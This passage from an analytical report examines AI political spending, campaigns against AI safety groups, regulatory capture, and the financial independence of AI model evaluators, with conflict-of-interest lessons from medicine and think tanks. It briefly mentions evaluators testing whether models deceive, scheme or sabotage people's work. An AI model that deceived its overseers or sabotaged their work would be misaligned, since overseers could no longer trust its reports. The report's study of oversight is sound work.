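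The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The general election results are weaker evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Sledge found shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

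### The campaign against AI safety groups

The argument over money intensified after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His posts about the dangers of AI drew 173 million views. Johnston then used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from critics of the AI safety movement and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts making each attack increased sharply after the resignation.

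Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, to Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, or to political groups including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Innovation Council Action's donors and budget are harder to establish than Leading the Future's. The White House shared a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* a separate effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

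Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with industry ties promoted these attacks, but weaker evidence that they organised them, because a resignation that millions of people read about would have provoked critics without coordination. He also searched for accounts that were already making the attacks, so his sample cannot show what proportion of all criticism came from the industry. The sample included critics with no known industry ties, among them some on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

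Some of the critics' figures are misleading. The Bull Moose Project claimed that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had already spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's article on the claim and calls it deceptive. The main AI safety funders gave about $554 million in 2025, far more than in earlier years, so the $5.9 billion figure almost certainly includes grants for unrelated causes such as malaria.

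Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and public fear creates demand for more evaluators and regulators. Parts of this loop exist, but they would also exist if the incidents were real and serious. To show that money had made the danger seem greater than it is, a critic would have to find incidents that the groups or journalists had exaggerated.

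### Does safety funding help AI companies capture regulators?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry gets rules that serve its own interests. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in 2023 that she expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would burden those companies most, because start-ups building less dangerous systems would not need a licence.

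Whether a licensing law favours large companies depends on whom it exempts. If complying with a licence costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but half of revenue for one earning $20 million. A law that covers both therefore gives the large company an advantage. If the law exempts the small company, only the large one pays, although the small one may face the cost once it grows.

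AI companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it, saying it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did, but researchers at two Open Philanthropy grantees, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, supported licensing. This is some evidence that they were not serving Anthropic.

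Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026 and would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, gives the charge of capture more support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate and one of the bill's sharpest critics, said it would make blocking a dangerous system extremely hard for the government. So at least part of the safety movement opposed the company when their interests diverged.

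### Does it distract from present harms?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of extinction would push bias, misinformation and privacy off the agenda. Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. RAND answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. They can, but a Senate committee with time for only one bill would find it harder to address both.

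By 2026, AI's present harms were getting plenty of attention. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, and in November voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Tarbell's fellows covered many of the same problems. Safety groups had also found new allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration with the Future of Life Institute calling for "Accountability for AI companies".

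This makes it hard to argue that safety funding pushed discussion of present harms out of public debate. But it does not address the narrower complaint about Congress in 2023, when donor-paid fellows were helping senators decide what to work on. Testing that complaint would require records from the senators' offices of which proposals they considered and dropped.

### Does industry money block regulation?

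Leading the Future's election results suggest that it got little for its money, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a super PAC can discourage regulation without winning many elections. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and the network still has more than $20 million.

The network also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. That cannot have changed many results, but it may have earned the gratitude of people who were sure to be in Congress. Not all the recipients opposed regulation. Hashim and Irwin found that the network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Researchers could look for a deterrent effect by checking whether legislators in states where the network was active became less likely to sponsor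 AI bills than similar legislators elsewhere.

### The example of California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest frontier AI companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Who | What they wanted | Is it in SB 53? |
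|---|---|---|
| Researchers at RAND and other Open Philanthropy grantees, 2023 | Federal licences for advanced AI | No |
| Seventeen academics, five of whom had undisclosed company ties, 2024 | More transparency from developers, and early warning systems | Partly |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A stronger version of SB 53, according to Amodei | No |

The law is closer to the academics' proposal than to the licensing plan, but that does not show that company ties decided the outcome. The licensing plan was for Congress, not California. Legislators may also have chosen transparency because it was the one measure most sides could accept, and after the veto Wiener had good reason to write a milder bill.

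We can't infer Anthropic's motives from the law either. Amodei says the company took a political risk by supporting regulation when it was unpopular, and that it was "not the limiting factor" in the bill's strength. Both statements may be true, but Anthropic already published a safety framework, so this part of the law burdened it less than it would burden a competitor without one. Its leaked federal bill, which came later, would have overridden significant parts of state law.

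In October 2026, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, who won his race for Congress. The gift came a year after SB 53 passed, so it cannot have affected the bill's wording. It may affect later bills, because legislators now know that writing an AI safety law can bring millions of dollars in spending both for and against them.

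## Are the evaluators of AI companies independent of those companies' money?

METR, the best-known evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Both need a company's permission to work inside it. Several evaluators also have donors or investors with a financial interest in an AI company, or staff who used to work for one.

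### Four kinds of dependence

Direct payment is the simplest kind of dependence. An evaluator that relies on one company's fees has the same reason to soften a harsh report as a think tank that relies on one donor.

Donors who hold equity in an AI company have less influence over an evaluator than a company that funds it directly. The company whose equity they hold cannot stop their grants, but they lose money if a report damages that company. They may gain from a report about a rival.

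Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can let anyone study OpenAI's unreleased models. Suppose half of an evaluator's reports rely on access to one company, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is:

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

The evaluator would expect to lose 5% of its future work even if the company had never paid it. Expelling an evaluator after a bad report would embarrass the company, which gives the evaluator some protection, but refusing a few requests for data would attract much less attention.

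An evaluator's staff may also have worked for the company, own its shares or hope to get a job there. An evaluator can ask one person to step aside more easily than it can replace a donor. However, AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, so an evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked for them might miss more problems.

### METR's donors, tokens and staff

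METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. The Audacious Project provided METR's first large grant. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is not among the donors METR names.

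OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR discloses the tokens and reports that it receives no company funding, but free tokens are still a gift. An evaluator that would otherwise spend $2 million a year on tokens saves that amount when a company supplies them free.

METR used to accept some donations from employees of AI companies. It now refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Because the rule covers gifts made at an employee's direction, it should also block gifts from an employee's donor-advised fund.

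METR's funding rule does not mention investors, or former employees who kept their shares. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early Anthropic funding round, and Schmidt Sciences, whose founders made their fortune at Google. Pooled funds may be another gap, because METR accepts money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its staff chose METR, the money would still have come from Anthropic shares, even though the employee did not direct the gift.

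Even with these gaps, the rule could cost METR a lot. Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's employees may have about $60 billion to give away. If they gave evaluators a thousandth of that each year, or $60 million, METR would have to turn down its share. The "Moloch" essay predicted that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic. METR's own rule makes slower growth more likely, so slow growth would be weak evidence that Anthropic's employees were avoiding METR because of its findings.

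METR's conflict-of-interest policy also covers its staff. They must write down the details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It is sensible to judge conflicts by an outsider's trust rather than the staff's sincerity, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

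### Redwood, Transluce, Apollo, Goodfire and SaferAI

Redwood Research depends heavily on its grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. When Redwood analysed the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, this indirect tie to Anthropic gave it no reason to be lenient and might have given it a reason to be harsh. The tie would matter more in a report on Anthropic.

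Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. A critical report on OpenAI could therefore help Anthropic, its competitor. The investment had been public for more than a year when OpenAI chose Goodfire, which suggests that OpenAI considered the risk acceptable. Readers of Goodfire's reports should also know about the investment and whether Anthropic still owns the shares.

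Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI systems. It says on its fundraising page that developers have used its tools to align models such as Claude 4. This suggests the tools work, but it also means that a company Transluce may evaluate uses them. If Anthropic or OpenAI paid for the tools, Transluce would risk losing a customer, as well as access, by criticizing them.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, received early funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. In 2025, it published a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Joint research gives Apollo access that few outsiders have, and OpenAI could decline to do more of it.

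SaferAI, a French nonprofit, needs less cooperation because it rates companies' risk management from documents they have published. This protects it from losing access, but it cannot check whether a company does what it promises in them. An evaluator inside the company can check this but depends on the company's goodwill.

FAR.AI, another nonprofit that tests models, accepts some company money. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps income from for-profit AI developers, including charities that act for them, at 10% of annual revenue, which limits how much FAR.AI could lose by offending them. FAR.AI generally charges companies market rates because it does not want charitable donations to subsidise them. This is a fair objection to free evaluation, in which donors pay for safety checks that a rich company could afford. But FAR.AI also signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent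 it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, so the cap does not guarantee that the public will see its findings.

### Anthropic's agreement to pay Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators inside the company to test its models and safeguards and look for signs of unintended model behaviour. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents the agreement as a step towards keeping a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to bring evaluators into the company.

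According to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), each company is committing at least $1 billion over five years, though Anthropic says only that each "expects" to invest that much in building capacity. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, more than the $157 million that Coefficient gave to technical AI safety research in 2025.

Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

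Accenture's conflict of interest probably comes less from its evaluation fees than from its business advising clients on using Claude. Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million in fees would be about 0.3% of its revenue. A small nonprofit that relied on the same fee would have far more to fear from losing it. But a report that Claude was dangerous could hurt Accenture's advisory sales and embarrass the consultants who recommended the model. Accenture also has a commercial reason to find faults before its clients do.

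Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding but will pay directly because neither exists yet. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, although the announcement gives each company five years to spend the money. Anthropic could also have started with a firm that was not such a large customer.

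METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like that of employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank, and said it could not veto their reports.

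OpenAI has divided its embedded evaluation among METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four evaluators makes it harder for the company to hide a problem by dropping one of them. It also makes each one easier to replace, so an evaluator that fears losing its place might become more cautious.

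The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that companies select their own outside evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), it proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. METR refuses company money, but this does not answer the objection, because Anthropic still decided whether to give METR access.

### The evaluators' own standard

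The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, has tried to define what makes an evaluation independent. Transluce founded the forum and still chairs it (Transluce, *Governance*), and METR helped to launch it (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The evaluators have therefore written the rules for their own independence, which is common in professions but gives them an interest in writing rules they can meet.

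The forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. An evaluator fills in a checklist and publishes it with the report. Two of its conditions are that the evaluated company had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant potential conflicts of interest. More specific items cover shares that a competitor owns in the evaluator and staff who work for the company or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

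In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators on the same day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher of philanthropy Rob Reich, and Stephen Casper, who had criticised researchers' undisclosed ties to companies. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, two of which deal directly with money.

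The letter's first condition is that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". A frontier AI company should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and they should not accept any reward that depends on their findings. The letter does not rule out a fixed fee, but a company that pays one could still decline to renew the contract after a critical report. The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, addresses that risk. It includes funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence that they will not lose income because of an unflattering report. The letter does not specify who should provide the money.

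The table applies these conditions to the two arrangements at Anthropic.

| Condition | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership or control by a frontier AI company | Appears to meet it | Appears to meet it |
| No other significant business with the company | Fails, because it is a large customer and business partner | Appears to meet it, though it receives free tokens |
| No reward that depends on the findings | No sign of such a reward | Takes no payment |
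| Secure funding after an unflattering report | Anthropic pays directly | Donors pay, and Anthropic cannot stop them |

The other three conditions, which affect money only indirectly, call for several evaluators for each company, openness about methods and findings, and access equal to that of senior employees. The letter would let a company redact a report only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It does not explicitly require a company to keep giving access to an evaluator that criticised it, although withdrawing access for that reason would presumably count as retaliation.

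### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of company ties in social media research, thinks the forum's members are much less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a charity with oil money paid the groups that inspected BP and Shell.

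One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley previously worked for OpenAI, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Longview Philanthropy. Such a career creates personal ties to a company and to funders, but it also provides experience that an evaluator needs. Bak-Coleman's map of these relationships does not measure their strength. He made it with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

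He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their AI shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to see an evaluator as independent. His answer follows the standard definition of a conflict of interest. But the replies are still relevant to how serious the conflict is, because a former employee who has sold every share has less to lose from a critical report than one who has not.

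People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by sending him AEF-1. His second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the standard itself. He notes that it runs to about 19 pages, while a widely used policy for medical journals takes about one, and that it ignores the large body of research on conflicts of interest. His main complaint about how it handles staff is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment and so misses job offers, past jobs and past consulting.

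- During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others. His earlier job does not appear in the report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to its safety document for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.

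The job talks are the most serious conflict, because a possible employer could read the report before deciding whether to hire the evaluator. But Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have told readers about the conflict even though the checklist did not require it. This supports his criticism of the checklist, but it also suggests that METR's own policy worked as a disclosure rule, whereas a stricter policy would have taken the evaluator off the assessment.

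Cunningham's former job at OpenAI was also public, and Bak-Coleman found it on Cunningham's own website. But readers of a risk report should not have to search for this information, and many academic journals would have required its disclosure. The checklist answer was nevertheless correct, because Cunningham no longer worked for OpenAI.

Hewitt's case raises a different concern, because he helped evaluate a model whose safety document he had contributed to. The two projects covered different subjects, so he was probably not judging his own work, but a sentence in the report about the earlier consulting would have let readers decide that for themselves. His website mentions the consulting and OpenAI's document lists his contribution, but neither substitutes for disclosure in the report itself.

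AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose relevant potential conflicts in general, and a careful evaluator could read that as covering job negotiations. But a careless or self-interested one could answer every specific question truthfully and disclose nothing more. Adding questions about recent jobs, consulting and pending offers would be easy.

Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR partly addresses this by naming many of its donors, but its list doesn't show which of them own AI equity. Readers have to already know, or look up, that Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

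Bak-Coleman's Goodfire example shows a similar gap for investors. If Goodfire evaluated OpenAI, AEF-1 would require it to disclose any shares that Anthropic still owns in it, but would not forbid the evaluation. He argues that the standard rules out control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly rule out control by a competitor, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

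Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for access is the hardest problem to fix. Even a checklist that records who paid for an evaluation cannot show whether the evaluators softened a sentence because they wanted the company to invite them back.

### Have evaluators published findings that hurt the companies?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times while relying on it for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on whether AI could take over AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, partly for its small sample and the way it framed questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

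Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed a different report more favourably. That report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented". The difference between the two reviews counts in METR's favour, because an evaluator that wanted to please or attack Anthropic would have less reason to vary its verdicts.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated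 a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR questioned Anthropic's risk report two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company would least want an outsider to do so. The timing is good evidence that METR was willing to annoy Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it was willing to cost Anthropic money. On the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which alarms people who worry about AI but may please investors.

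Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not check it. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

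This explanation is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But the same details could also be embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to a particular redaction. Although METR had refused Anthropic's money, it was not free to publish everything it saw. It did keep control of its methods and conclusions, and it could tell readers where important evidence was missing. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

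Other evaluators have also reached unwelcome conclusions. In 2025, SaferAI rated no leading AI company's risk management better than "weak". But SaferAI uses public documents, so its record is not evidence of how evaluators behave when a company could deny them access.

Evaluators with industry ties have sometimes published criticism that embarrassed AI companies. But published criticism doesn't show which findings evaluators left out or which tests they decided not to propose. It is also weak evidence about paid evaluators, since the clearest examples come from METR, which refuses company money.

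Accenture's work could usefully be compared with METR's if both evaluated the same Anthropic models. Suppose each reported independently on the same 20 safeguards, and METR found serious faults in eight while Accenture found faults in two of those eight. Payment might explain the difference, but so might skill, access or methods. A third evaluator that took no company money and used Accenture's methods would help separate these explanations. Anthropic would also have to let all three publish enough detail for outsiders to compare their findings.

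## What do disclosure, recusal and refusal of money catch, and what do they miss?

Disclosure can show readers that an expert has a conflict of interest, but the conflict remains, and experiments suggest that people don't allow for it enough. Recusal, refusing money, capping it and selling shares do more to reduce a conflict. But institutions lose expertise or income when they use these measures, and none of them removes an evaluator's need for access to AI companies' models.

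### Medical journals

Authors use the standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) to list who supported the paper and any other financial ties they had in the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting fees and patents. Peer reviewers must disclose their conflicts to the editor and should withdraw if they might be biased, according to *Conflicts of Interest*, a journal's copy of the committee's rules.

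The *Editorial and Journal Policies* of the science journal PNAS set a longer look-back period, requiring authors to disclose relevant financial interests from the past 48 months, including those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. The journal suggests that authors consider whether an interest would embarrass them if it came out after publication. Bak-Coleman, who criticised AI evaluators for asking only about current jobs, writes that every conflict-of-interest policy he has read also covers recent ties.

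PNAS bars people from reviewing a paper if they have co-written another with any of its authors in the past 48 months. But it lets people who own shares in a company the paper could affect review it, if they disclose the shares and believe they can judge the paper fairly. In a field as small as AI safety, the co-author rule would exclude many of the best-informed reviewers.

PLOS's *Competing Interests* has a tougher rule for commentary. PLOS editors will not publish a non-research article, a category that includes most AI policy proposals, if they think a competing interest could bias it or reasonably appear to. Casper and colleagues found a proposal with five authors who had unlisted company ties. An editor following this rule might have rejected it even if those ties had been disclosed.

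### Committees that write heart guidelines

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology jointly publish guidelines on treating heart disease, which can affect the sales of drugs and devices. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) sets these rules for the committees that write them:

- Employees and board members of health-care companies may not join.
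- At least 51% of members must have had no relevant ties in the six months before work starts. Nobody may add a relevant tie until the guideline is out.
- A member with a tie to a product, or to a competing product, may discuss recommendations about it but may not vote on them.
- Fees that a member gives to charity still count as a tie. Selling publicly traded shares ends that tie immediately.
- Ties worth $10,000 or less in total do not count.

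Each guideline lists which members sat out which votes. Staff also check members every six months against Open Payments, a federal database of company payments to doctors. This check is much better than rules that rely on people's honesty, but no comparable public database covers AI companies' payments to researchers.

The rules still leave room for influence. A member who cannot vote can persuade those who can, although the chair may ask anyone who exerts undue influence to leave. Members of the committee that oversees the guidelines also vote on each finished document regardless of their own ties.

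The look-back period is short as well. An earlier ACC/AHA guideline used 12 months, and a disclosure framework from the Association of American Medical Colleges uses 24. A shorter period makes it easier to recruit experts, but someone who finished consulting for a drug company in January could join a committee in August and vote on that company's drug.

### Congressional witnesses and think tanks

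Witnesses from outside government who testify to the US House of Representatives must list any federal grants and foreign government money related to the hearing that they, or any organisation they represent, received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025).

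The list does not include private donors. An AI policy institute could get its whole budget from a foundation that owns AI equity, and its witness would not have to mention the foundation.

Witnesses can also avoid disclosing their employer's funding by testifying in a personal capacity. Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* found that 90 of 137 think tank witnesses since 2021 had done this. The Senate had no disclosure rule for witnesses. The House Armed Services Committee went further than the general rule and asked about money from weapons makers. A committee that handles AI bills could likewise ask about money from AI companies and donors with AI equity.

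Many think tanks do not disclose who funds them. In January 2025, the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, rated the top 50 US think tanks and found that nine were fully transparent about their funding, 23 were partly transparent and 18 revealed nothing. By March 2026 its tracker covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, about 40% of which named no donors, according to the institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The institute uses these figures to criticise groups that supported the Iran war, but its scores rest on yes-or-no questions whose answers anyone can check, such as whether a donor list includes anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more.

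On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a survey in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The Quincy Institute's figure for the United States is higher because the institute looked at the most prominent think tanks and counted partial disclosure. In Britain, Who Funds You?'s *October 26 Ranking update* (2026) added three think tanks to its lowest grade, E, and removed two that were no longer active.

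Readers would not learn enough about AI funding even from a perfect score. A think tank can earn one by listing each donor and the exact amount given, without mentioning that its largest donor owns shares in Anthropic.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can harm the people who receive it. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes their experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion, and guessed the value.

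Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, their advisers also earned more when the estimators guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in one of these groups could read how their adviser was paid in a bold note under the suggestion.

| Average across the six jars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
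|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the average gap between suggestion and guess grew by only $2.47, from $5.17 to $7.64. Estimators who knew about the conflict ended up with larger errors than those who didn't.

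Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had warned the estimator, or they may have exaggerated to make up for the estimator discounting their advice. Advisers also recorded their honest estimates. Their suggestions exceeded these estimates by an average of $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed.

The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the increase in discounting was not, and the changes in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold. With disclosure, the average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pushed the average in the right direction, but individual guesses were more scattered and less accurate.

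A second experiment dealt with some of these problems. It had 261 participants, who estimated the prices of real houses and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody would miss it. Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on pay.

Even blunt warnings may fail. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The researchers warned some of them that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly affected the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

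### When disclosure works better

In three later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews these experiments.

Cain and Banker reply that advisers in these experiments often gave answers they knew were false, so they were easy to catch. In the study of punishment, a bad adviser was certain to be penalized once the listener asked for it. Real experts are usually biased without meaning to be, and can plausibly defend what they said. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the reply applies well to AI policy, where nobody can check a forecast about future models against a known answer.

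The coin-jar experiment is also an imperfect guide to AI policy. Its student advisers were anonymous and could not turn down the conflict of interest. A think tank has a reputation to protect, and its director may refuse a grant that would look bad on a public donor list. Much of the benefit of disclosure may come from discouraging such grants, an effect the experiment could not measure. Hagendorff and Meding discuss the coin-jar findings but still want machine learning researchers to disclose their interests.

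*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found one practical remedy, showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A legislator who receives a conflicted report could therefore ask for a second report on the same question from someone with no conflict, though such a person may be hard to find in AI policy.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research that found patients trust doctors less if they believe doctors accept gifts from drug companies. This does not show that publishing the payments lowers trust, because patients who already distrust doctors may be quicker to suspect gifts. Even if publishing them did lower trust, that might not protect patients. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice they distrusted, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide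 in private.

A payment database can be useful even if patients never look at it. AHA/ACC staff use one to find guideline authors who fail to report a financial tie, and this work requires only a few careful readers.

### Recusal

Recusal removes a conflicted person's vote, and works well when colleagues without the conflict can take over. The cost is lost expertise, which could be high in AI safety. Suppose a panel of 15 had to follow the AHA/ACC's 51% rule, so that at least eight members were free of ties. Suppose also that it counted grants from Coefficient Giving as a tie, and that 72% of researchers depended on them, in line with Coefficient's estimated share of funding. A panel picked at random could expect this many members without the tie:

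15 × 0.28 = 4.2

The organisers would have to look outside the usual circle for the rest. That might improve the panel, but some outsiders would know less about frontier models.

Recusal does little about an institutional conflict. If a donor pays for everyone's salary, there is no unconflicted colleague to take over.

### Refusing a donor's money

An institute that refuses a donor's money doesn't have to worry about losing a grant from that donor. METR, for example, turns down gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But refusing money reduces an institute's income and can make it more dependent on its other donors.

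Suppose an institute's $10 million budget consists of $3 million from a donor who owns AI equity, $5 million from a donor who does not, and $2 million from small donors. If the institute refuses the first donor's money, its budget falls to $7 million and the second donor's share rises from 50% to 71%. Refusing the money removes a conflict over AI shares but gives staff more reason to fear offending the remaining large donor.

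Refusal also works only if the institute knows where its money comes from. A donor it has refused could still give anonymously through a donor-advised fund.

### Capping each donor's share

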